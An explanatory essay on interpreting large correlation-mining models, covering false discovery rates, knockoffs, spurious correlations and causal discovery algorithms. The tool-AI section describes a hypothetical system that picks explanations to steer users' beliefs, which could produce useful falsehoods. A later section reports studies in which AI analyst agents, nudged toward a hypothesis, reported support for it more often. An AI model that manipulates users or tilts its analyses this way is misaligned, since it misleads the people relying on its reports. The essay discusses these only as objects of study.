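# Can people understand a model that selects millions of correlations as possible causes?

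## What the question asks

Machine learning fits computer programs to data so that they can predict things such as tomorrow's ozone level or a hepatitis patient's chance of survival. The programs do this by finding correlations, which are tendencies of two quantities to vary together. Scientists usually also want to know what causes the ozone or the deaths, because a cause gives them something to change. When a program analyzes a few dozen quantities, a researcher can examine the correlations one at a time and ask which reflect causes. Programs can now analyze so many quantities that nobody could do this, and it is unclear whether people can still understand the results.

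A hypothetical health study records 100,000 quantities for each of 500,000 people, including blood proteins, genetic variants, diagnoses, diet, income, and hours of sleep. Each quantity is an input variable, something that researchers measure in the world and give to a model. There are about 5 billion distinct pairs of these variables (100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2). A system checks every pair and returns 1 million of them, one in 5,000, as possible causal links. Each link includes a candidate cause, which is a variable that the system selected because it correlates with an outcome and that may or may not cause it.

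At one minute per pair, a person would need 16,667 hours to read the list of a million pairs, or a little over 8 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The system has already saved a lot of labour, since reading all 5 billion pairs would take about 42,000 working years. But a minute is only enough to read two names and a number, and the pairs are related to one another. With a million pairs among 100,000 variables, the average variable appears in 20 of them. To consider whether A influences C through B, a person has to look at two pairs that share a variable, and the list contains at least 19 million such combinations, which would take another 158 working years at a minute each.

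Millions of correlations is a realistic number. *Signs, causes and machine learning*, by the columnist David Weinberger (2018), described systems with tens of thousands of variables and hundreds of millions of densely connected data points.

### Correlations and causes

A kitchen fire, a smoke alarm and a scorched ceiling are enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a fire breaks out on 10 of 10,000 evenings, and every fire sets off the alarm and scorches the ceiling. Burnt toast sets off the alarm on 10 other evenings and does no damage. The chance of a scorched ceiling is then 0.1% on an evening picked at random, but 10 in 20, or 50%, on an evening when the alarm goes off. The alarm and the scorched ceiling are strongly correlated, so an insurer with only alarm logs could use them to decide which kitchens to inspect.

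The fire is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the alarm and the ceiling and so makes the two correlate, although neither causes the other. Someone could show this by pressing the alarm's test button on randomly chosen evenings and checking the ceiling afterwards. The chance of a scorched ceiling would stay at 0.1%. Setting a variable from outside and watching what changes is called an intervention. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the 50% is p(y|x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to occur, and the 0.1% is p(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone makes x occur. A causal explanation is an account of the second kind of fact. It covers what would change the outcome and, ideally, the steps leading to that change.

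Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, arranges such questions on a ladder with three rungs. The first rung, association, covers how likely the scorch mark is, given the alarm. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone pressed the button. The third, counterfactuals, covers single past cases, such as whether this ceiling would have stayed white last Tuesday if the toaster had been unplugged. Pearl holds that information from a lower rung can never answer a question on a higher one. A correlation alone does not even show the direction of influence. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out that a model trained only to predict can treat "fire predicts alarm" and "alarm predicts fire" as equally good.

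The confounder is also often unmeasured. Weinberger imagines a model that predicts who leaves oversized tips from a hundred small signs, such as double-clicking on buttons that need one click. If the signs work, they may all result from a fear of embarrassment or a need to be liked, neither of which appears in the data. Other correlations are coincidences. KMWorld's *Approximately causal* mentions the well-known correlation between yearly swimming pool drownings and the number of films starring Nicolas Cage. A list of a million pairs can contain links like those between fire and ceiling, alarm and ceiling, and Cage films and drownings, all in the same format.

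### Three meanings of "understand"

People who disagree about whether a model is understandable are often using the word differently.

Understanding a model sometimes means being able to predict its output. In a test called forward simulation, researchers give people a new patient's measurements, ask them what the model will return, and count how often they are right. Evidence of this kind of understanding has to come from experiments on people.

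Understanding a model sometimes means knowing which input variables affect its output, and through which computations. An explanation is faithful if it reports this correctly, even if the world works differently from the model. Researchers test faithfulness by altering an input or switching off part of the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

Understanding can also mean knowing how the world works well enough to say what an intervention would do. Experiments on the model alone can't establish that. Somebody has to press the button, give the drug or find a situation close to such a trial.

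The insurer's kitchens show that a person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A clerk might learn to predict the model's inspection list perfectly. An engineer might confirm, by deleting one column of data after another, that the model relies only on the alarm log. Both could still believe that noise scorches paint. A firefighter who knows exactly how ceilings burn might have no idea which addresses the model will pick.

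A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. In Weinberger's example, of the people to whom a reliable model gives a 72% chance of over-tipping, about 72% do. A model may be very reliable even if it is opaque, meaning that people can check its predictions but cannot follow how it reaches them. Much of the argument over the past quarter-century has been about whether that reliability is good enough.

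### How the dispute began

Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. Both picture nature as a box that turns inputs x into outputs y. In the data-modelling culture, to which Breiman assigned 98% of statisticians, analysts assume a fairly simple equation for the inside of the box, estimate its coefficients from data, and interpret them as information about nature. In the algorithmic culture, the other 2%, analysts treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y accurately on new cases.

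Breiman had worked for years as a consultant and thought most statisticians were fooling themselves. Their conclusions, he wrote, were "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." His best evidence was that many different models fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 of 30 variables for a linear equation. Many of the resulting equations generally have an error within 1% of the lowest, but they differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting points, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

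Breiman still believed that opaque models could provide information. In records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each, logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, predicted who died with a 17.4% error rate, and variables 7 and 11 appeared most important. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had an error rate of 12.3%. When Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error increased, variables 12 and 17 appeared most important instead. He concluded that the goal is "not interpretability, but accurate information."

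Scrambling a column in a data file gives information about what the forest relies on, but it changes nothing in a patient. Variables 12 and 17 were so closely correlated that either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. If one of them causes the disease and the other merely follows it, a doctor cannot tell from these error rates which to treat.

David Cox and Bradley Efron made a related complaint at the time. Cox wanted descriptions of data that are "potentially causal", and Efron observed that the ultimate goal of most statistical surveys is to identify causal factors. Pearl, who quotes them both, came to see Breiman's two cultures as two styles of describing data, neither of them causal. He nonetheless defends a division of labour in which a causal model determines what to estimate, an opaque algorithm makes the predictions, and people interpret only the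 causal model. This is attractive when researchers already have a causal model, but they lack one for 100,000 health variables.

In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008), then editor in chief of *Wired*, took the case for prediction much further. He wrote that, with enough data, "Correlation is enough", and science could advance without models or mechanistic explanations. His examples were Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links with no theory of why one page was better than another, and the biologist J. Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from the ocean and found thousands of unknown species. Venter could say almost nothing about these species except that their sequences matched no others. The examples are sound, but they are easy ones for the thesis, because people can rank pages by prediction and catalogue species by detection without knowing what would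 happen if they changed something.

Critics answered that the purpose of science is to explain things, and that without causes nobody can tell a real correlation from a coincidence. *Approximately causal* grants the value of causal models but defends a weaker form of Anderson's view. Causes fully determine where each scrap of confetti lands at a parade, but they include the breath of nearby children and the static on spectators' coats, and no one could track them all. Some medical outcomes may likewise have a complete causal explanation that is too long for anyone to read.

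### Can a machine simply report what it found?

The same difficulty came up in an argument about the safety of advanced AI. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited exchange between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched a powerful AI as a two-line program that computes the predicted result of a hypothetical action and then prints it. He developed the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research group concerned with dangers from AI. There he defined an "agent" as an AI that calculates which action would best serve some goal and carries it out. A "tool" makes the same calculation and then summarises it for the user, giving the recommended action, the likely intermediate outcomes, and the other actions that scored well.

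This was modeled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the person. Karnofsky argued that practically all software already works this way or could, and that people can inspect and reject a recommendation before anything happens. He also saw no reason to expect a program to deceive people if it has no goal beyond following its instructions to calculate and display.

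Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that the "report" step of the plan is a harder problem than it sounds. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It recommends a pawn move, the user asks why, and the true answer is a search tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, ending in positions that a formula has scored. In another example, a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

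Yudkowsky thought that requiring the machine to give only understandable answers would create new problems. A program that selects explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs is optimising the user as well as the plan. It may favour self-fulfilling prophecies if it scores explanations by how accurate those beliefs become, or useful falsehoods if it scores them by how well things turn out.

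In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky answered that software developers had solved the reporting problem many times. He said he could not have made sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but did not need to, because the route map showed what the program predicted and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. He wrote, "Most AI algorithms are not humanly understandable." He also noted that a person who wants to see only the most significant events inside a fast, complex program needs another program to decide which events are significant. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had good interfaces for seeing why their system recommended a film, and asked for real cases in which the tool approach had failed. Neither produced decisive evidence on the point.

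Later developments favoured Yudkowsky on transparency. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky conceded that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, seems to make the transparency he had expected "extremely hard" to achieve. He did not give up on tools altogether, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. The evidence from the protein example is more mixed. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Chicago Booth reports that there is no easy way to examine what it learned about protein evolution. But laboratories can determine a protein's shape independently and compare, so users can check an answer even though they cannot follow how the system reached it.

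Both men had a point, partly because they were asking for different kinds of understanding. Deep Blue's search tree shows what the machine relied on to choose the pawn move. A strong player might give a short, correct reason for the same move, but that reason would be about chess, regardless of what the machine had computed. The route map similarly leaves out the search and shows the route on a picture of the roads, which the user can already read and can check by driving. Such interfaces are possible when people already understand the subject. For most of the million pairs in the health study, no such picture exists, so a display that explained them would have to supply one along with the model's results.

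## Statistical theory: how many of the selected correlations are real

Explaining a million pairs is wasted effort if most of them are correlated only by chance in the sample. To a statistician, a correlation is real if it holds in the whole population from which the 500,000 people came, and false if it exists only among those who took part. A real correlation doesn't have to be causal. The smoke alarm and the scorched ceiling are correlated because the fire causes both. Statisticians can often estimate how many correlations on a list are false, but they can rarely tell which ones.

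### Testing 5 billion pairs

Researchers usually test a correlation by calculating its p-value, which is the probability that two unrelated variables would show a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. They commonly call the correlation significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so an unrelated pair has a 1 in 20 chance of passing. If none of the 5 billion pairs in the health study were related, about 250 million would still pass.

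The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 5 billion, or 1 in 100 billion. The chance that the list contains any false pair is then at most 5%. However, many weak but real correlations miss this threshold.

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected findings that are false. Their procedure has become the standard one:

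1. Choose an acceptable rate q, such as 0.05.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and write p(k) for the one in position k.
3. Find the largest k for which p(k) is at most kq/m.
4. Select the first k findings.

With ten tests and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.024 and 0.0245, and the rest are above 0.2. The fifth is under its limit of 0.025, so the procedure selects all five, including the fourth, which is above its limit of 0.020. The Bonferroni correction would select only the smallest.

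If the procedure selects 1 million pairs in the health study, the cut-off is 1 million × 0.05 ÷ 5 billion, or 0.00001. When nearly all the pairs are unrelated, about 50,000 of them fall below this cut-off by chance. So up to 50,000 of the million selected pairs are probably false. Pairs just under the cut-off are more doubtful than pairs far below it, but the results don't show which pairs are false.

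| Rule | Cut-off p-value | Weakest correlation that passes with 500,000 people | Expected false pairs if nearly all pairs are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 250 million |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 1 million selected | 0.00001 | 0.0062 | 50,000 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00000000001 | 0.0096 | 0.05 |

### When the tests are correlated

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but the tests in a health study are far from independent. If the heavier participants happen to have been born in March slightly more often than the others, then waist size, body fat and shoe size will probably also correlate with birth month, so one coincidence puts several false pairs on the list.

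Later work extended the guarantee to some forms of positive dependence, but *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) explains that this condition is hard to verify for two-sided tests, which look for both positive and negative correlations. If the tests can depend on one another in any way, the guaranteed limit on the rate grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 5 billion tests this factor is about 23, so a 5% limit becomes 115%, which is no limit because the rate can't exceed 100%. Restoring the 5% limit would require setting q to about 0.002.

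Many statisticians had conjectured that this worst case never arises for two-sided tests with normally distributed noise. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, found a counterexample in which the true rate is above 0.0104 when q is 0.01. That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, proved that the ratio of the true rate to q can grow without limit as q shrinks. The ratio grows slowly, however, and *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that a small enough q still guarantees any false discovery rate a researcher wants.

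In practice, the variation in the share of false findings between data sets is a bigger concern than its average. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests with a typical correlation of 0.1 between them. The average share of false findings across many data sets was within 1% of its predicted value, but the share in single data sets had a standard deviation of 58% of that value. If the tests in the health study behaved similarly, a list with 50,000 expected false pairs could easily contain 20,000 or 80,000, and Sun's formula gives even larger variation at stricter cut-offs. Sun also estimated the false share in each data set from the overall shape of its results. On 1,000 realistic data sets, these estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true shares. Researchers could therefore give a much better error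 estimate for a particular list than q alone provides.

### Nearly everything correlates a little

Besides false correlations, a study this large can select real ones that are very weak. The sample correlation of two unrelated variables is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the number of people, or 0.0014 for 500,000 people. A true correlation of 0.01 is seven times as large and usually passes even the Bonferroni threshold, though one variable then accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in the other.

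The psychologist Paul Meehl called the background of weak but real correlations the "crud factor". He and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables from about 57,000 Minnesota high school students, and all 105 pairs were statistically significant. Chance cannot explain this, because chance correlations shrink as samples grow. People differ in wealth, age, health, and patience with forms, and each of these slightly affects many answers. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) make a similar point about genetics. They consider it nearly impossible for tens of thousands of other measurements all to be uncorrelated with what a small model leaves unexplained.

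Suppose that the true correlations in the health study are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. About a third of all pairs, or 1.7 billion, would then pass the Bonferroni threshold. The false discovery rate would be close to zero, but the list would be useless. To cut it to a million pairs, the system would have to drop every correlation weaker than about 0.038, and at that cut-off one variable would still explain only 0.14% of the variation in the other. A list can therefore have a very low error rate because the test only checks whether each correlation is exactly zero, and almost none are. Researchers with large samples have to consider how large each correlation is instead, and no theorem determines how large it must be to matter.

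### Equally good models with different variables

A system that tests each pair of variables separately keeps every pair that passes. If waist size and body fat both correlate with diabetes, both go on the list. Many systems instead build a compact model, which predicts an outcome from a few variables and drops those that don't improve the prediction. Once waist size is in the model, body fat may improve the prediction very little, so whether it is included can depend on chance.

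Suppose ten underlying conditions affect an outcome, and the data contain three nearly interchangeable measurements of each. A model needs only one measurement per condition, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible models, all about equally accurate. Two models picked at random share an average of only 3.3 of their ten variables. If two people each took the variables in one of these models as the causes of the outcome, they would usually disagree about most of the causes.

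Breiman gave an early demonstration of this with 32 neural networks that had about equal error. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Statisticians now use "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. Examining the whole set is more informative than examining one model, because a variable that appears in every good model is hard to replace, while one that appears in a third of them probably has substitutes.

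More data help distinguish a cause from a variable that merely follows it, but if the cause is measured imprecisely, the wrong variable can look stronger even in a large sample. Suppose A causes an outcome and has a correlation of 0.30 with it, while B merely follows A and has a correlation of 0.95 with it. B's correlation with the outcome is then 0.285. In samples of 500 people, B looks stronger than A about 13% of the time, and in samples of 500,000 it practically never does. But if the recorded values of A have a correlation of only 0.9 with the true ones, A's observed correlation with the outcome falls to 0.27, below B's, and B looks stronger in nearly every large sample.

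Searching for compact models also makes a good fit by chance more likely. Fan and colleagues took data on 90 people and used a standard method to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. The method selected 25 of them, and its fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. But there are more than 10^91 ways to choose 25 measurements from 47,292, so some sets could fit well by chance. Fan and colleagues therefore worked out the distribution of how well the best 25 would fit an outcome unrelated to any of the measurements. They call a fit below the 90th or 95th percentile of that distribution a "spurious discovery".

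### Knockoff variables

Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced a remedy for some of these problems in 2015. For every input variable, the researcher generates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same statistical relationships with the other inputs as the original. The knockoff is made without using the outcome, so it contains no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs contain. The researcher then trains a model on the originals and knockoffs together, and scores each original by subtracting its knockoff's importance from its own.

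If a variable doesn't help predict the outcome once the others are known, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of negative scores is therefore a rough estimate of how many positive ones are due to chance. Suppose 1,000 variables score above t and 49 score below −t. The estimated share of false selections among the 1,000 is (49 + 1) ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The researcher uses the lowest t at which this estimate is at most q.

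The version for general models, which Candès and colleagues published in 2018, guarantees a false discovery rate of at most q for any sample size, any way of scoring importance, and any correlations among the inputs. A researcher can compute the scores with an opaque neural network and keep the guarantee. The main condition is that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the inputs. For 100,000 variables that include diet and income, researchers can only estimate this distribution, and a poor estimate weakens the guarantee.

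Knockoffs also require more than a correlation: a variable must add information about the outcome when all the other measured variables are known. If the insurer's data include fires, the alarm log should not be selected, because it adds no information about the ceiling. But the log is selected, and counts as a true discovery, if nobody recorded the fires.

The procedure still has difficulty with close substitutes. A knockoff of waist size must be related to body fat just as waist size is, so if waist size and body fat are almost identical, the knockoff is almost identical to both. Waist size then cannot clearly beat its knockoff, and the procedure may select neither waist size nor body fat. Researchers can test the two measurements as a group, which gives a vaguer but safer finding that something about body size matters. They also generate the knockoffs at random, so a second run may return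 a somewhat different list.

### Must large databases contain false patterns?

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that the problem goes well beyond a badly chosen threshold. They dispute Anderson's claim that correlation is enough. They define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they try to prove that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

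Part of the argument comes from Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when order becomes unavoidable. Every string of nine binary digits contains three equally spaced digits that are the same, but the eight-digit string 01100110 does not. Any six people include either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. Ramsey's theorem generalises this to groups of any size. A large enough database must contain a group of the chosen size whose members are all related in the same way, even if the data came from coin tosses.

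A database with no correlations at all would satisfy the theorem. If each pair of variables in the health study is labelled "correlated" or "uncorrelated", known bounds guarantee that the 100,000 variables include at least one group of ten whose pairs all have the same label, but that label may be "uncorrelated". Guaranteeing larger or more complicated patterns takes far more data, and Longo conceded in *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017) that the required size is "truly 'huge'".

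Unavoidable patterns can serve as a baseline. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (Pawliuk and Waddell, 2017) starts from a theorem that at least about a quarter of all triples must match, meaning that their three members are all related or all unrelated. It then applies this to the 1984 voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, counting two members as similar if they differed on at most 5 of 16 votes. In this data, 59% of triples matched, far above the minimum of 24.8%, and the excess is evidence of real structure. In the health study, a million pairs chosen at random would form about 1,300 triangles of three variables all linked to one another, so a list with many more than that would contain real clusters.

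Calude and Longo also argue from compression. A program can shorten a file only by exploiting regularities in it, and almost all possible strings have too few. They calculate that a random string of 2,048 binary digits has a chance below 10^−82 of shrinking by 13.6%. They conclude that most possible databases are random and their correlations meaningless. But they cite 13.6% as the average amount by which good compression software shrinks files. If actual files routinely shrink this much, they are not typical of all possible strings, and the conclusion does not carry over to measured data.

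Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, proved that with p independent variables measured on n people, the largest correlation between any two is close to 2√(ln p ÷ n). With 100,000 variables and 500 people, this is about 0.30, which is large enough to be mistaken for a real relationship. With the same number of variables and 500,000 people, it is about 0.0096. The figure rises very slowly as variables are added and falls quickly as people are added. For chance to produce a correlation of 0.1 among 500,000 people, the study would need about 10^543 variables. A large database therefore does not produce many strong spurious correlations, provided that it has many people as well as many variables.

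The warning applies better to data recorded over time. Yearly counts of drownings and Nicolas Cage films form short series, and neighbouring years are rarely independent. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* that two unrelated series align easily if both are simple, such as steady upward trends, but very rarely if both are complex. They measured complexity by how poorly a series compresses, and in their simulations false correlations were far more common between smooth series than between rough ones. They recommend reporting complexity alongside every correlation and distrusting strong correlations between simple series.

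### When AI agents choose the analysis

The corrections above all depend on knowing how many tests a researcher ran. That number is often unknown, because a researcher can analyse the same pair in many ways, by excluding different people or adjusting for different variables, and report only one. With 20 independent analyses of an unrelated pair, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but nobody can calculate it without a record of what the researcher tried.

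AI agents, which write and run their own analysis code, can make such attempts with very little effort. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four language models carry out 4,946 analyses of three data sets. Within each data set, every agent tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity. One was a well-known data set used to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. When 29 human teams analysed it, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. The agents disagreed in much the same way, and on a question about television news and political views their estimates ranged from negative to positive.

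Agents encouraged to hunt for support for the hypothesis reported that the data supported it more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. A separate AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the most aggressive instructions and 21% under the sceptical ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so a user could still pick a favourable analysis from those that passed.

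Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents assigned different beliefs reproduced 72% of the gap between ideological camps among 42 human teams that had studied immigration data. As a remedy, they propose the Agentic Bootstrap, which relies on agents being cheap to run. The agents sample many plausible analyses and log each one, which gives a distribution of results instead of a single answer. The distribution depends on which alternatives the agents consider. Miao and colleagues' agents varied their choices along seven fixed dimensions. Bertran and colleagues' agents had more freedom, and *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from them did not fit a fixed list of categories.

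Such a distribution is also easy to misread. In the blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a researcher who signs as Jessica describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reanalyse one of her studies in many ways. Claude Code summarised the results by counting how many of the analyses were significant. She objects that the analyses are not a random sample of anything. A finding that is significant in 80% of them is not therefore 80% likely to be true, because adding more analyses of one kind would change the percentage without changing the evidence.

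A simpler safeguard is to seal half of the records until the search is over. The agents could search freely in the records of 250,000 people, fix their analysis, and then test their million pairs on the other 250,000. The number of tests would be 1 million, however many attempts came before, so the Bonferroni threshold would be a manageable 1 in 20 million. This test would remove most of the pairs that were only luck, but not those that result from a confounder or a faulty measurement, because both halves have the same confounders and faults.

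## Causal theory: what correlations can show about causes

A pair that passes the test in both halves of the health study may still not be causal, but data on other variables can sometimes help show whether it is. Since about 1990, researchers have used this to develop causal discovery methods, algorithms that infer causes from data, often without an experiment.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

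Researchers draw causes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose all the relationships are linear, and the correlation is 0.5 both between A and B and between B and C. In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C only through B, so A and C have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Among people with the same value of B, A and C are uncorrelated. If B is instead a common cause, A ← B → C, all these correlations are the same. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* explains that these two graphs and the reversed chain, A ← B ← C, have the same likelihood, so more data would not distinguish them.

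In a common-effect structure, A → B ← C, A and C are uncorrelated overall but become correlated when a researcher holds B fixed. For example, fires and burnt toast are unrelated across all evenings, but when the smoke alarm is sounding, a fire is much more likely if nobody has made toast.

| Graph | Correlation of A and C | The same, holding B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.25 | 0 |
| A ← B ← C | 0.25 | 0 |
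| A ← B → C | 0.25 | 0 |
| A → B ← C | 0 | −0.33 |

A v-structure is a place where two unlinked variables both point to a third. If two graphs of any size have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, they imply the same zero correlations and belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) explain in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that data can identify this class under certain assumptions, but generally not the true graph within it.

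Classes vary greatly in size. If ten variables form a single line with no v-structures, the class has ten members, because any of the ten could be the origin. If every pair of the ten is linked, any causal order is possible, so the class has 3,628,800 members. A method can report an arrow with confidence only if the arrow points the same way in every member.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour named after their first names, finds the equivalence class by testing correlations. Suppose a household records every evening whether there was a fire, whether toast burned, whether the alarm sounded and whether the dog barked. Fires and burnt toast often set off the alarm, and the alarm often makes the dog bark. Fire and toast each have a correlation of 0.5 with the alarm, and the alarm has a correlation of 0.6 with barking. Fire and toast therefore each have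 a correlation of 0.3 with barking, and none with each other. The algorithm works from the data alone:

1. Link every variable to every other, which makes six links.
2. Delete the link between any two uncorrelated variables. This removes the link between fire and toast.
3. Delete the link between any two variables that become uncorrelated when a neighbouring variable is held fixed. Holding the alarm fixed removes the links from fire and toast to barking. (The algorithm then tries holding two variables fixed, and so on, but here this removes nothing more.)
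4. Look for v-structures. Fire and toast both have a link to the alarm, and they were uncorrelated without holding it fixed, so the alarm must be their common effect: fire → alarm ← toast.
5. Direct any other link for which only one direction fits. If barking set off the alarm, then fire and barking would be uncorrelated overall, and they are not. So the arrow is alarm → barking.

The algorithm recovers every arrow here without anyone pressing the test button. If the household had recorded scorched ceilings instead of barking, the algorithm would link the ceiling to the fire but could not determine which caused the other, because the correlations would be the same if scorched ceilings started fires.

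### Where the assumptions fail

*Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* lists the assumptions behind such methods. These include that there are no hidden common causes and that variables are uncorrelated only when the causal graph implies it, a condition called faithfulness. The algorithm also needs enough data to tell when a correlation is zero. All three conditions are doubtful in a study with 100,000 variables.

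If nobody records the fires, no variable in the data can account for the correlation between the alarm and the ceiling, so the PC algorithm links them directly. One unrecorded factor that influences 1,000 variables makes all 499,500 pairs among them correlate, and the algorithm would keep all those links even with perfect data. A related method, Fast Causal Inference, allows for hidden causes but supports weaker conclusions. In the household with the dog, it would still show that the alarm affects the barking, but not that fires affect the alarm, because an unrecorded factor might produce the correlation between them.

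Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel. Suppose exercise reduces weight directly but also increases appetite, which raises weight by the same amount. Exercise and weight are then uncorrelated, so the PC algorithm deletes their link in step 2. In step 4 it makes a worse mistake by marking appetite as a common effect of exercise and weight, which reverses the arrow from appetite to weight.

Researchers had long defended the assumption on the grounds that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. But with a limited sample, a researcher has to treat any correlation below some threshold λ as zero, so a near-cancellation leads to the same mistake. Uhler and colleagues drew the strength of each arrow at random between −1 and 1 and checked whether every correlation that should be detectable was above λ. In graphs of 10 variables with an average of two neighbours each, at least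 one fell below λ about 90% of the time for λ = 0.01, and about 70% of the time for λ = 0.001.

They also proved a lower bound for trees, which are graphs with only one route between any two variables. With p variables, the chance of failure is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). For λ = 0.01, this is 9% with 10 variables, 63% with 100, and more than 99.99% with 1,000.

One undetectable correlation is enough to count as a failure, so the result is stronger evidence against recovering a perfect graph than against recovering a mostly correct one. In trees, undetectable correlations come from weak arrows and largely disappear if all the arrows are strong. But in graphs with many routes between the same variables, strong influences can also cancel out. Uhler and colleagues conclude that, without special assumptions, the number of variables has to grow more slowly than √(n ÷ ln n), where n is the sample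 size. For 500,000 people this expression is only about 195, though it describes a rate of growth and not an exact limit.

The number of tests is another obstacle. In a large sample, nearly every pair of variables correlates a little, so step 2 deletes few links. Holding one variable fixed at a time could then require 500 trillion tests for the health study. An early mistake also changes which tests come later. *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* notes that the running time increases steeply in graphs where some variables have many neighbours.

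### A search through a million variables

Greedy Equivalence Search scores each graph instead of running separate tests. The score rises with the graph's fit to the data and falls with its number of links. The algorithm starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. When no addition improves the score, it removes links in the same way. Fast Greedy Equivalence Search stores scores for reuse and divides the work among many processors. *Scaling up Greedy Causal Search for Continuous Variables* (Ramsey, 2015) reports a run on a million variables that took almost 18 hours.

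In *A million variables and more*, Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues (2016) used a revised version of an earlier algorithm to search for causal links among a million variables, which took 11 hours on 120 processors. They simulated 1,000 cases from a graph with a million arrows, so only about one pair of variables in 500,000 had a direct link. The algorithm found 95% of these links, and 94% of the links it returned were real. It was less accurate about direction, and 83% of the arrows it returned were correct. These figures come from a single run, but they show that size alone does not make causal discovery impossible.

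However, the simulated data were very favourable to the algorithm. All relationships were straight lines with bell-shaped noise, and there were no hidden causes or feedback loops. Every arrow was fairly strong, and the average variable had only two neighbours, which left few routes whose effects could cancel out. When Ramsey and colleagues simulated 30,000 three-category variables joined by 60,000 links, the algorithm found 46% of the links and 24% of the arrows.

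Ramsey and colleagues also applied the method to about 51,000 points in a scan of a resting person's brain. It returned between 6,013 and 127,533 links, depending on how heavily the score penalised each link, and there was no known graph to compare them with. The researchers acknowledge that the brain has feedback and unrecorded common causes, which no method could handle at that scale.

Simulated data can also contain clues that real data lack. An effect varies because its causes vary, and it adds some variation of its own, so in typical simulations variables vary more the later they come in the causal order. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, wrote a simple program that sorts variables by how much they vary and assumes that causes vary less than their effects. On simulated data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two much more sophisticated methods. When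 they rescaled all the variables to vary equally, their program and NOTEARS both did far worse. In real data, how much a variable varies depends partly on its units, such as grams or kilograms. Reisach and colleagues do not expect this clue to affect the PC algorithm or Fast Greedy Equivalence Search.

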